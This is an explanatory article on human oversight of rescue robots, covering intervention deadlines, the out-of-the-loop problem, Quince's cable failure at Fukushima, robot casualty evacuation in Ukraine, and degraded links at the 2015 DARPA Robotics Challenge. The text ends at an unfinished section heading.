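# Human oversight of autonomous rescue robots when the supervisor can no longer intervene

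## What a supervisor of an autonomous rescue robot does, and how the power to intervene is lost

Rescue robots are mobile machines that go where people cannot safely go after a building collapse, a flood or an industrial accident. They look for casualties, map the damage and measure hazards such as gas or radiation. For most of their history, people have driven them by remote control. Newer machines can do part of the work on their own, and the person in charge then becomes a supervisor, who is responsible for watching one or more robots and correcting them if needed, whether or not that person can drive them. An intervention is any human act during a mission that changes what the robot does, from setting a new waypoint to triggering an emergency stop.

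Suppose a robot the size of a shoebox has crawled into a gap in the rubble of a collapsed apartment block and is searching for survivors with nobody steering it. Its supervisor sits in a vehicle across the street. She has a map that grows as the robot's laser scanner measures new surfaces, and a camera picture that arrives a few seconds late and freezes when the radio signal weakens. The map and the picture are her only sources of information about the slab above the robot or the floor in front of it.

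The conditions inside make the windows worse. Robin Murphy, a roboticist who counts the 2001 search of the World Trade Center site among her career milestones, described them in an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025). Robots matter most for people trapped more than 20 feet (about 6 metres) below the surface, where other tools fail. Dust hangs in the air there, and the robot stirs up more. Water turns the concrete dust into an acidic slurry that corrodes cameras and moving parts. The supervisor must also divide her attention, because the rest of the rescue team depends on her to report what the robot has found.

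### From driving to watching

Rescue robots have different degrees of autonomy. In teleoperation, or direct remote driving, a person commands each movement. In supervisory control, the person sets a goal, such as a doorway on the map, and watches the robot carry out the movements. In directed autonomy, the robots choose and execute their own tasks, and the supervisor changes their priorities or assigns a single task, such as a second look at a stairwell. In full autonomy, the robot completes its mission with no human input to its actions after launch.

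*Telesystems* (Murphy, 2019), the teaching slides for Murphy's robotics textbook, includes an older definition of supervisory control by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In this definition, one or more people give directives intermittently and receive information continually, while a computer runs its own control loop through the robot's sensors and motors. The supervisor may rarely direct the robot, but the definition assumes that she never stops receiving information from it.

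Real missions mix these modes. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle called NavLab crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego, and its computer steered for about 2,800 of the roughly 2,850 miles. People helped with jobs such as getting on and off the interstate. Murphy calls the trip autonomous but not fully autonomous. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a finer scale with ten levels, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, so it does nothing if she doesn't respond. At level 6 she has a limited time to veto, and if she doesn't respond, the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs her.

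Most rescue robots in use are largely teleoperated. In *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, Schneider and Wildermuth (2016) found that robots in the field were either teleoperated or semi-autonomous, which typically meant that a pilot set a waypoint and the autopilot flew there. Robots that could search a whole area by themselves and return a map of what they found existed only as experiments. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) still described disaster robots as mostly teleoperated, with little or no autonomy to help the operator. They attributed this to unstructured, changing surroundings, the need for human judgement on questions such as whether a victim is alive, and distrust of autonomous systems among people in high-risk industries.

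Those overviews are several years old, and neither counts the robots in service in 2025 and 2026. But Murphy's interview of early 2025 still describes an operator who works with the robot throughout and can stop it to assess the scene, so remote driving with some automatic help seems to be the normal case today. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, 2025) lists firefighters, along with drivers and pilots, as operators who are moving from doing a task to monitoring automated ones. This is mostly a forecast for firefighters with ground robots, though a drone pilot already monitors an automated task when they set a waypoint and watch the autopilot fly to it.

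### Five steps and a deadline

An intervention requires five steps. The supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and decide what to do. Her command must then reach the robot and improve its behaviour.

The first two steps draw on situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most of the field uses, divides it into perception (knowing what is happening around the robot), comprehension (knowing what it means) and projection (knowing what is likely to happen next). Projection is easy to overlook, but a supervisor who sees the robot and understands its route without foreseeing where the route ends sees no reason to hurry.

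All five steps take time, and together they must take less time than the harm does:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(reach) + *t*(change) < *T*(harm)

Both periods start when the robot begins to go wrong, before its supervisor could first see the problem. A delayed link therefore adds time twice, once as the picture travels to the supervisor and again as the command travels back to the robot.

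In an example with invented numbers, a robot moving at 0.25 metres per second picks a route across a cracked slab with a survivor underneath. The slab begins 3 metres ahead, so *T*(harm) is 12 seconds. The supervisor is looking at the screen and has nothing else to do.

| Step | What takes the time | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 s of picture delay, 1 s to see the turn | 4 |
| Understand | comparing the dusty picture with the map | 4 |
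| Decide | choosing between a stop and a new route | 2 |
| Reach | command delay | 2 |
| Change | the robot brakes | 1 |
| Total | | 13 |

She fails by one second, and more diligence would not have helped much. Without the two link delays, the total would fall to 8 seconds and she would be in time. She would also be in time if the robot moved at half the speed, because the deadline would then be 24 seconds. But if, at that lower speed, she had been watching an uneventful feed for an hour and needed 16 seconds rather than 4 to work out what she was looking at, the total would be 25 seconds and she would fail again.

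The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If she had managed to send the robot an emergency stop at the last moment, a command that only halts it, the robot might have stopped with its tracks on the slab. A meaningful override has to arrive in time, be based on enough understanding, and leave people safer, and an emergency stop can fail to meet the last requirement.

Murphy's slides describe a real case with the same structure, involving the DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft whose pilots worked through a satellite relay with a 7-second communications lag. Their display suited engineers diagnosing a fault after a flight better than pilots flying the aircraft, and people also need a moment to drop what they are doing. When the aircraft got into trouble, Murphy writes, the experts could not get back into control in time. Because they were experts, a lack of training alone can't explain the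 failure.

The inequality also helps classify the ways a supervisor can lose her power to correct a robot. While the link is broken, *t*(reach) is infinite. A larger team of robots lengthens *t*(notice), because she can look at only one at a time and must trust the others to keep working acceptably. If her skills have faded, she decides more slowly and may act badly on her decision. If the interface offers only a stop button, she may intervene in time and still leave the casualty no better off. Finally, *t*(understand) is long for someone who has only been watching, a problem psychologists have studied for more than forty years.

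### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who must take over a task they have only been watching do it more slowly and less well than people who were doing it all along. The founding text on this problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Bainbridge wrote that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These tasks include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she argued that people are badly placed to do either.

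On watching, she relied on vigilance experiments from around 1950. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Forcing the operator to keep a log does not cure this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Schneider and Wildermuth mention a suggested working time of more than an hour for a ground rescue robot, so a single battery charge may outlast the attention of the person watching. (A camera feed from a rubble pile is busier than a steady gauge, so the half-hour limit may bind less tightly there. It is a warning more than a measurement of rescue work.)

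Taking over is even harder. Operators who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of it, made up of predictions and half-made decisions, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for the process. An operator summoned by an alarm has no time for this and must act on minimal information. Her manual skill has also faded with disuse, though the unusual situation requires more skill than average.

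Automation can also hide a growing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for the fault holds the readings steady until it can correct no more, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe such a case in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific used the rudder to compensate for a gradually failing engine, and the pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A rescue robot that corrects for a slipping track without alerting its supervisor could likewise hide the problem until it can no longer compensate.

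For Bainbridge, whether designers should rely on a person to step in depends on the time available, the condition described on the previous pages. If a process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual response is usable. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response can be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, designers should not build the process.

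Her paper was an argument built on other people's findings. The experiment that gave the problem its name in the research literature came twelve years later, from Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules to reach decisions, and then let the program fail. They varied how much control the person had before the failure. As Gawron summarises the five conditions:

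- with no automation, the person decided and acted alone;
- with decision support, the program made suggestions and the person decided;
- under "consensual" control, the program decided and acted once the person concurred;
- under "monitored" control, the program decided and acted unless the person vetoed it;
- with full automation, the person did nothing.

Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the program failed. The share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation, and the amount of control the person kept was a major factor in how much awareness she lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) explains that, after this shift, a driver who has handed over the wheel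 but still watches the road perceives individual facts but understands less of what they mean together. Similarly, a supervisor at a rubble pile would see the robot turn but be slow to realise where it was going, and telling her to pay closer attention would do little to help.

If passivity is the cause, one remedy is to leave the person part of the task, and Kaber and Endsley tested which part. Thirty university students cleared moving targets from a screen before the targets reached a deadline at its centre. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing the work, from fully manual to fully automatic, and in some runs handed the whole task back to the student for one minute at random moments. Students cleared the most targets when the computer helped carry out actions but the person alone decided the strategy. They cleared fewer when person and computer worked out the strategy together.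 They missed the most targets when they worked without any automation. The task was much simpler than a rescue and the trials lasted only ten minutes, but the results don't support the idea that manual control is best at everything.

### How far the laboratory results carry

A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch pooled 18 such experiments. The more of a task the automation took over, the better people and machine performed together on ordinary runs, with a rank correlation of +0.51 (+1 means that the two orderings always agree, −1 that they are always opposite). When the automation failed and people had to resume the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance, with a correlation of −0.34. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". More automation also went with lower situation awareness (−0.29), though only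 five of the eleven relevant experiments showed a loss, and two showed a gain.

The more useful finding for robot designers is that performance after a breakdown starts to suffer when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers singled out these experiments after the fact, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but the direction agrees with what Endsley and Kiris found. A robot that maps a void and flags a warm shape stays on the safer side of the boundary, but it crosses over when it picks which void to search next, and directed autonomy consists of such choices.

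In all but four of the 18 experiments the participants were students, so the results may not apply to professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning raised this objection in 2019, using data from professional crews in a simulated nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and on the researchers' own measure it improved their situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

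Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulation had not properly tested their model, because a valve in the plant failed while the computer assistance kept working. The awareness measure covered which readings mattered, whereas a test of the model would have covered what the readings were at that moment. The study had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions and no measure of routine performance for comparison. The crews' own ratings did show the out-of-the-loop pattern. Wickens and Onnasch were defending their own model, but their point about the valve looks right. They also conceded that it remains open whether the effect holds in complex real work.

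In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning disagree more deeply with this line of research. They argue that nobody can predict how a complex system will behave from its parts, so they would rather collect design principles from real settings than deduce performance from a scale of automation levels. Rescue work is a reasonable candidate for this approach.

The dispute over the valve also helps distinguish two kinds of failure that a supervisor of robots will face. In the first, something goes wrong in the building, such as a floor shifting or a gas reading climbing, while the robot's automation keeps working. More automation may well help the supervisor then, as it seems to have helped the nuclear crews. In the second, the automation itself fails, as when the map is wrong or the robot mistakes a shadow for a floor. The laboratory results are about this second kind, and nothing in the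 nuclear study contradicts them there.

### Is a needed intervention a defect?

Murphy first assumed that rescue robots would all be autonomous. She told Uncrewed Systems Technology that one of her group's biggest findings was that the work has to be cooperative, which she calls human-robot complementarity. Disasters vary so much that nobody can even simulate the range of things crews keep encountering. The robot should therefore handle the details of driving so that the operator can stop, assess and figure out what is going on. On this view, intervening is part of the operator's job. For robots that extend a person's presence into a distant place, Murphy's slides describe teleoperation as the "desired end-state".

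In navigation tasks modelled on disaster response, Chiou and colleagues found that operators did better when they could switch between driving and letting the robot drive than when they were confined to a single mode, such as pure teleoperation. Letting control pass between person and robot during a mission is called variable autonomy. When the researchers also let the robot's software initiate the switch, performance improved further in simulation, but on a physical robot the operator and the software sometimes made conflicting switches. Designers therefore have to build in complementarity, because a person and a capable robot will not reliably achieve it on their own.

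Many engineers aim for a robot that takes a task, carries it out without supervision and comes back with the information. They therefore see every human intervention as a sign of something the robot could not do. Murphy's slides also present this position, in which teleoperation is a "workaround", especially for poor perception. Chiou and colleagues cite research that trains software to choose between levels of autonomy, with the explicit goal of minimising human interventions such as recovering the robot from failures.

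This position is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The worked example above supports it, because when the deadline is 12 seconds and the supervisor needs 13, protecting the survivor depends on the robot recognising cracked slabs rather than on the supervisor being more attentive. Bainbridge, who criticised designers for wanting to eliminate the operator, reached the same conclusion about fast failures. The engineers' method also improves with use, since the next supervisor need not repeat an intervention once a team has recorded it and fixed the problem.

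The two sides disagree about how often failures repeat. Fixing defects one at a time works where new failures resemble earlier ones, as they do in a warehouse and to some extent on a road. If Murphy is right about disasters, a large share of the failures will be new each time, and the list of defects will never be complete. Bainbridge adds that as engineers make interventions rarer, the supervisor gets less practice for those that are still needed. Nobody seems to have measured what fraction of interventions in real rescues could have been prevented by a fix made after an earlier intervention. Measuring this would do more to settle the disagreement than further experiments on students.

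Like the engineers, Murphy wants to be able to teleoperate every robot, both to debug it and to get it back. But she warns against counting on teleoperation as "Plan B" unless the designers have explicitly provided for a smooth transfer of control. Teleoperation also requires a working connection to the robot, which is hard to maintain inside a damaged building.

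## Lost cable and radio links: Fukushima Daiichi and casualty evacuation in Ukraine

A supervisor who is alert, well trained and aware of the problem may still be unable to intervene. This happened to the crew of the Japanese robot Quince in October 2011, and Ukrainian crews risk it every time they send a ground robot to collect wounded soldiers. In both deployments, people mostly drive the robots by remote control, so a crew that loses the link loses all control, including steering.

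### Why the robots at Fukushima ran on cables

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in eastern Japan. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions badly damaged three reactor buildings. On 17 April the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sent in two PackBots, small American tracked robots, which surveyed the ground floors of the buildings. For the upper floors TEPCO used Quince, a 26-kilogram tracked robot with four swivelling legs, each with its own track for climbing stairs.

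Quince's developers built it to search enclosed spaces after disasters and had not considered a reactor accident. Its chief developer, Koyanagi (2012), in *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題*, describes radiation and communication as two problems beyond the rubble, steep stairs and heat. Shielding heavy enough to protect the electronics would have spoiled a small robot's mobility. The thick concrete that keeps radiation inside a reactor building also blocks radio, and after tests in such a building his team concluded that driving the robot by radio was impossible. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants* (Yoshida, Kawatsuma and colleagues, 2012), which Koyanagi co-wrote, says more mildly that tests at Hamaoka, another Japanese nuclear plant, showed that a wireless link would not be robust.

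So the team replaced the radio with a cable that could carry at least 30 megabits per second. According to TEPCO slides titled *Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (Arahata, 2016), the whole conversion took two months and included better stair climbing, extra cameras and sensors, and simpler controls.

The cable also caused problems. A robot needed several hundred metres of it to reach the top floor, and had to lay it around every landing on the way up and take it in again on the way down. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* preserves the deleted diary of an anonymous PackBot operator, who trained with about 300 metres of optical fibre on an automatic reel. The robot climbed the stairs backwards and had to turn 180 degrees on each cramped landing, while the driver, relying on a camera with a narrow view, tried to keep the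 tracks off the fibre. Once, a technician from outside the team drove a truck over a tether and nearly severed it.

### How Quince came to a halt on the third floor

Quince had been on five missions by 20 October 2011. Its sixth and most ambitious mission was to climb from the first to the fifth floor of the unit 2 reactor building, measure radiation on every floor and film the spent fuel pool at the top.

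Quince reached the fifth floor, filmed the pool and turned back with its measurements, but stopped on the third floor. According to Leiß (2014), in *Urban Search and Rescue Robots*, student slides that summarise a paper by the developers, the cable had jammed in the drum that was supposed to wind it in, and the cable had to be cut. Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* also reports that the robot became immobile first and lost communication later. A later article by Kon in the same outlet, *New robots to be sent into nuke plant where first failed*, instead reports that the robot suddenly shut down and all communication ceased.

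The first version seems more likely, because its source is closer to the developers. If it is right, the operators' commands still reached the robot for a time but were of no use, because its own cable was holding it in place. Cutting the cable removed the obstruction but also the only channel of control, since this Quince had no radio. The robot ran on its own battery, so it may still have had power after the cut, but it could no longer receive commands.

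TEPCO abandoned Quince because nobody could walk in and carry it out. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the robot had measured 9 millisieverts per hour on the first floor and 40 on the third. TEPCO's *Investigation on the operating floor of the Reactor Building of Unit 2* (2012) put the expected dose for the next robot mission in the building at 4.5 millisieverts. At the third-floor reading, a person would absorb that dose in under seven minutes, which was hardly enough time to find the robot, which by then weighed about 50 kilograms, free it and bring it down two storeys of damaged stairs.

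Of the five steps of an intervention, the operators had noticed the problem and may well have understood it, but they had no command that could reach the robot and change anything. They had unlimited time, in a sense, because a robot standing in an empty building was hurting no one. The damage was financial and small compared with that of the accident itself. The Japan Times' *Upgraded Quince robots ready for second foray* (2012) gives an estimate of 15 to 20 million yen for developing the two replacement robots.

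### What the successors changed

Quince 2 and Quince 3 left the Chiba Institute of Technology, near Tokyo, on 20 February 2012. The institute's *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2*, a short list of problems and remedies, begins with the cable drum, which the developers replaced with a fully automatic winder. They also redesigned the operator's display and added warnings to it. The August 2012 issue of Nuclear Engineering International describes a screen with seven camera views, including one of the winder, and a figure for how much cable the robot had let out. These additions help a driver notice problems sooner, with some chance of seeing the cable bunch up on the drum before it locks.

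Each robot now carried a radio in case its cable failed. Radio signals could not reach through the building from outside, but they could cross a room. If one robot lost contact, the crew would drive a second one close enough to restart it by radio, and both would return together. PackBot crews had independently reached a similar conclusion and always used their two robots as a pair, so that one could support the other.

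The helper is a sensible remedy, but its obvious weakness is that it has to climb the same stairs on a cable of its own. The developers' mission record up to July 2012 includes no such rescue, so it's hard to say how well the idea would have worked. There is better evidence for the winder. On 27 February one of the new robots reached the fifth floor, although barriers kept it away from the side of the pool. Modern Power Systems' *Fukushima unit 2 undergoes survey by robot* called reaching the floor a technical success, given the first Quince's fate. On 13 June a successor repeated the whole five-floor survey and filmed the pool. Two months later both new robots were still in use.

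Cable problems continued at Fukushima Daiichi more than twelve years after Quince stopped. TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Snake-like Robot Cable Issues* (2024) explains cable trouble with another robot during an investigation of the unit 1 containment vessel.

### What stopped the robots, and how often

The loss of Quince is the most famous setback at Fukushima, but most of the others had different causes. The list below follows the log in Chiba Institute of Technology's *過酷災害対応ロボットRosemary* (2012), with causes added from Leiß and from *Nuclearized Robotics*, a set of slides by Kawatsuma, an engineer at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

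| Date | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2011 | Install a water gauge in a basement | Failed: stair landings were smaller than on the blueprints |
| 8 July | Unit 2, floors 2 and 3, dust samples | Done |
| 26 July | Unit 3, floor 2, check of cooling system | Incomplete: obstacles blocked the stairs |
| 23 September | Unit 2, floor 1, radiation survey | Done |
| 24 September | Unit 3, floor 1, radiation survey | Done |
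| 20 October | Unit 2, floors 1 to 5, film fuel pool | Done, but the robot never came back |
| 27 February 2012 | Unit 2, floor 5, survey and dust samples | Done |
| 21 March | Unit 2, instrument room, dust samples | Done |
| 23 May | Unit 3, instrument room | No entry: the explosion had pushed the door inward |
| 13 June | Unit 2, floors 1 to 5, film fuel pool | Done |
| 4 July | Unit 1, instrument room, with a PackBot | No entry: the robots could not open the door |

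In four of eleven missions, a landing, an obstructed staircase or a door stopped the robot. In another, the link failed. Only the link failure led to the loss of a robot, because in the other four cases the operators could see the obstacle and drive the robot back. Eleven missions is a small sample, and the crews improved as they went.

Kawatsuma counts more than 20 robots and several tens of operations over the whole emergency phase, up to mid-December 2011. Two robots did not return. One was Quince, and the other was probably a T-Hawk, a small camera aircraft that had engine-control trouble over unit 2 on 24 June, according to the slides. Kawatsuma records no accidents caused by radiation, the hazard the engineers had worried about most. Arahata mentions a PackBot that had accumulated over 40 sieverts, many times what would kill a person, and kept working with some parts replaced.

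The best-known failure figures for rescue and military ground robots come from Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, who in 2005 combined ten studies covering 15 models. On average, the robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. Common causes included limited wireless range and too little bandwidth for video. A robot with a battery like the PackBot's, which the diarist said lasted about four hours, would fail about once every two to five charges. Robots have improved since 2005, so these figures better describe how unreliable they were when Quince was in development than how often they fail today.

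Carlson and Murphy also separated physical failures from human ones, and failures that a crew could repair on the spot from those it could not. Whether a crew can make a repair depends on the place as much as the fault. A jammed drum is easy to fix on a workbench, but nobody could fix one on the third floor of unit 2.

### Why people drove them by hand

Some of the robots at Fukushima had autonomous functions that nobody used. Chiou and colleagues cite this as an example of the distrust of autonomy they see in high-risk industries. Some automatic help would have been welcome, because the operators were plant workers with only brief training who drove for many hours in protective suits. One operator, who kept a diary, complained about working the controls through layers of gloves and having to switch a game controller between driving and arm movement halfway up a staircase.

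Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because Arahata's slides show that TEPCO used self-driving vehicles on the same site. Unmanned dump trucks, guided by satellite navigation and laser, carried rubble about one kilometre to storage. Their route was fixed and their position could be measured, but neither was true for robots inside the reactor buildings. The PackBot operators switched on their robot outside so that it could pick up satellite signals, and found that its compass directions went wrong once it was indoors. Quince's first mission failed because the blueprints were wrong about the landings. A robot that planned its own route from those drawings would have started from the same error, with no driver watching the staircase.

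Autonomy of the kind available in 2011 would probably not have saved Quince either. The jam was mechanical, and a robot that drives itself home on a locked cable gets no further than one that a person drives. To escape, it would have needed a way to release the cable and then descend two storeys unattended, on stairs that trained crews found difficult while watching every movement. (Engineers could have built the release quite easily. The descent was the hard part.)

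The people who reviewed the response emphasised organisation more than software. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* lists the organisation and operation of the robot teams among its major lessons, and Kawatsuma's slides recommend a specialised body that trains on mock-ups. TEPCO followed this advice on a small scale before the February 2012 mission, when its crew of five employees rehearsed for two days in the less damaged unit 5. Rehearsal helps a crew avoid a jam, but it doesn't help once the link is lost.

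### Ground robots that carry the wounded in Ukraine

The Ukrainian robots are also mostly remotely driven, but they work outdoors, over much longer distances and against an enemy who wants the link to fail. They are low wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry ammunition and supplies forward and bring people back. The same vehicle sometimes does both in one week. Commanders use them for evacuation because small attack drones now monitor the roads near the front so closely that an ambulance or stretcher party may not survive the trip.

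In one well-described civilian case, on 25 April 2026, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps sent a robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the contested zone near Lyman, in the country's east. According to Defense News (2026), the robot carried a blanket on which an operator had painted "Grandma, get on!", and a reconnaissance drone flew overhead. On the same day, two other brigades used a ground robot to extract a soldier wounded in an ambush.

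Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the military carried out more than 9,000 missions with ground robots in March 2026, or about 290 a day. His figure combines logistics and evacuation, so the number of patients can't be worked out from it. Earlier in April, one medical battalion ran six evacuations in one day with two robots, which drove a combined distance of roughly 300 kilometres. This averages 50 kilometres per evacuation, more than 150 times the length of the fibre on the PackBot's reel. The ministry contracted 25,000 ground robots for the first half of 2026, and the General Staff credits robotic platforms with reducing personnel casualties by up to 30%.

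All of these are official or military claims, or press accounts that rest on them. The story of the 77-year-old comes from the corps that rescued her, and the account of the wounded soldier appeared in UNITED24 Media, an outlet that the Ukrainian government set up. This doesn't make the events doubtful, and independent bodies would have trouble checking anything in that zone, but it does limit what the numbers can support. A ministry that is buying robots by the tens of thousands has reasons to publicise successful runs, and "up to 30%" is close to meaningless as a measurement without a method or a comparison.

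Data are missing on how often a crew loses contact with a robot on the road and what then happens to the person it is carrying, which is the information that matters most for human control. If crews lost contact on only one mission in a hundred, that would still be 90 times in March.

Radio links are lost mainly to jamming and terrain. A jammer transmits noise on the robot's frequencies until the robot's receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. A ground robot's antenna sits low, so a ridge, a ruined house or a line of trees may also be enough to block the signal. A drone can carry a relay that passes the signal over such obstacles, and Schneider and Wildermuth describe chains of ground robots that could relay it for one another. However, each relay is another machine that the enemy can jam or destroy. Fibre, the remedy chosen at Fukushima, is immune to jamming, but it can snag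 or tear, and a truck can drive over it.

The other remedy is to make the robot less dependent on the link. At a conference on drone autonomy in Lviv in April 2026, Yevhenii Lesin, deputy commander of Ukraine's 412th Brigade, described autonomy as a tool for lifting a human's burden, so that people have time to decide how to use it, which is an argument for supervisory control. For an evacuation robot, the most valuable addition would be the fairly modest ability to keep following a known track for a few minutes without a driver. It is harder to decide whether the robot should do this than to determine whether it can.

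### What a robot should do when nobody can reach it

When contact breaks, the robot follows a fallback behaviour that its designers or crew chose before the mission. The common choices are to stop, wait for a set time before doing something else, retrace the route, or continue. The best choice depends heavily on what the robot is carrying and where it is.

| Fallback | What the robot needs | Empty robot in a reactor building | Robot with a patient under fire |
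|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes | Nothing gets worse, though it may stay there for good | The patient lies in the open and gets no closer to treatment |
| Wait, then act | A timer and a second behaviour | Cheap, and enough for a brief fault | Reasonable for a short time only |
| Retrace the route | A record of the route and sensors good enough to follow it | Suits a radio link; with a cable, the robot may run over its own slack | Works against a blocked signal, less well against a jammer that covers the whole road |
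| Continue | The ability to finish alone | May collect more data, and may end up even further out of reach | Brings the patient nearer to help if the robot is already heading home |

The instruction "retrace the route" is ambiguous, and the wrong interpretation could kill someone. A robot may lose its signal while carrying a casualty back from the front. If its software sends it to the last point where it had a signal, it will turn round and drive the patient towards the fighting, but if the software makes it follow its outward track back to the start, it will continue home. When an empty robot loses its signal on the outward trip, both instructions send it back the way it came, so a crew that tested only that case would not notice the difference.

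The choice between stopping and carrying on can be put as a rough comparison. Let *r* be the risk, per minute, that a stationary robot gets hit, let *t* be the length of the outage, and let *q* be the added risk of an accident if the robot drives on without a supervisor, such as tipping into a crater. For small risks, continuing is the safer choice when

*r* × *t* > *q*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 2% per minute and *q* is 10%. A three-minute outage exposes a waiting patient to a risk of about 6%, which is below *q*, so the robot should stay where it is. A ten-minute outage raises that risk to about 18%, so driving on is better. The two risks are equal at a little over five minutes. For a bleeding patient, driving on becomes the better choice sooner, because delay adds a risk of its own.

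For Quince, *r* was practically zero because no one was shooting at it and it had no one aboard. The chance of a fall on a damaged staircase, *q*, was considerable. Stopping was therefore the right behaviour however long the loss of contact lasted, even though contact was never restored.

Standing still is therefore not safe in itself. The stop functions that regulators require assume that the least can go wrong when a machine is stationary, which is true of most machines. TEPCO, for example, could leave Quince where it was at Fukushima. But the assumption fails for a robot carrying a wounded man along a watched road. He may be unable to climb off, as the woman near Lyman presumably could have done. His comrades may also go out to get him, exposing themselves to the danger the robot was supposed to spare them.

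Any rule of this kind is hard to apply because nobody knows at the start of an outage how long it will last. The usual compromise is a timer that makes the robot wait a few minutes and then drive home. Hours before the mission, someone has to set the timer by guessing *r* and *q*, without knowing which stretch of road the robot will be on or how badly the patient is hurt. The supervisor's judgement still governs the robot through this setting after the link is lost, but she can no longer change it.

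A complete loss of contact is the simplest case to plan for. Often the link only degrades, so commands still get through but images arrive late or in fragments, and the supervisor has to decide whether she knows enough to send a command. The organisers of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition for disaster robots, deliberately created these conditions in 2015.

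## The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015: operators working through a poor connection

On 5 and 6 June 2015, 23 teams brought robots to a fairground in Pomona, California, for the finals of a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA set up the contest in response to the Fukushima accident. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point, and each team had one run a day. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) records that three teams scored the full eight points and that the South Korean team KAIST won with a time of 44 minutes.

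The operators sat in garages about 400 metres from the course. Most could drive their robots directly as well as supervise them. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, a post-mortem by one of the competing teams (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues), reports that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Typically an operator marked the valve on a camera image, the software worked out how to reach it, and the robot kept its own balance.

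### What the operators could see and send

DARPA deliberately degraded the connection to encourage supervised autonomous operation, according to the official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov and colleagues, 2018). IWL, which supplied the equipment for cutting the signal, gives the exact limits in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*.

| Link | Direction | Capacity | When it worked |
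|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Both ways | 9,600 bits per second | Always |
| Fast | Robot to operator only | 300 million bits per second | All the time on the "outdoor" tasks (car, door, stairs); in one-second bursts on the "indoor" ones (valve, wall, surprise task, rubble) |

Between the bursts, the fast link carried no data for up to about 30 seconds, and the teams did not know the schedule. The blackouts got shorter on average during a run, and they stopped after the first 45 minutes.

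The slow link would have needed almost nine hours to carry what the fast one could deliver in a second. Operators could send commands at any time, but during the indoor tasks they could see the results only occasionally. Quince's operators, by contrast, could not get commands to their robot at all.

(The sources disagree about the delay. IWL gives 1.25 seconds for a test signal to go to the robot and back, and Krotkov and colleagues give about half a second. IWL also mentions a stricter speed limit for test signals, so both figures probably overstate the delay for a real command. At 9,600 bits per second, a command of 100 bytes takes less than a tenth of a second to send.)

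Teams adapted to the bursts. Some compressed a complete set of images and laser measurements so that it took only a third of a second to send, then sent it three times a second so that at least one copy would get through. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes how the German team behind the four-legged robot Momaro combined the two links, using the slow one for data that had to arrive promptly. Several teams sent the robot's joint angles over the slow link and drew a "ghost" of the robot in its current pose inside the last 3D scan, so the operator could keep working while the picture was out of date.

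The ghost was only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position. Boston Engineering, which DARPA chose to lead an independent study of the operators, saw robots perform the whole gripping motion while the valve was beside the hand.

### A drill stuck in a wall

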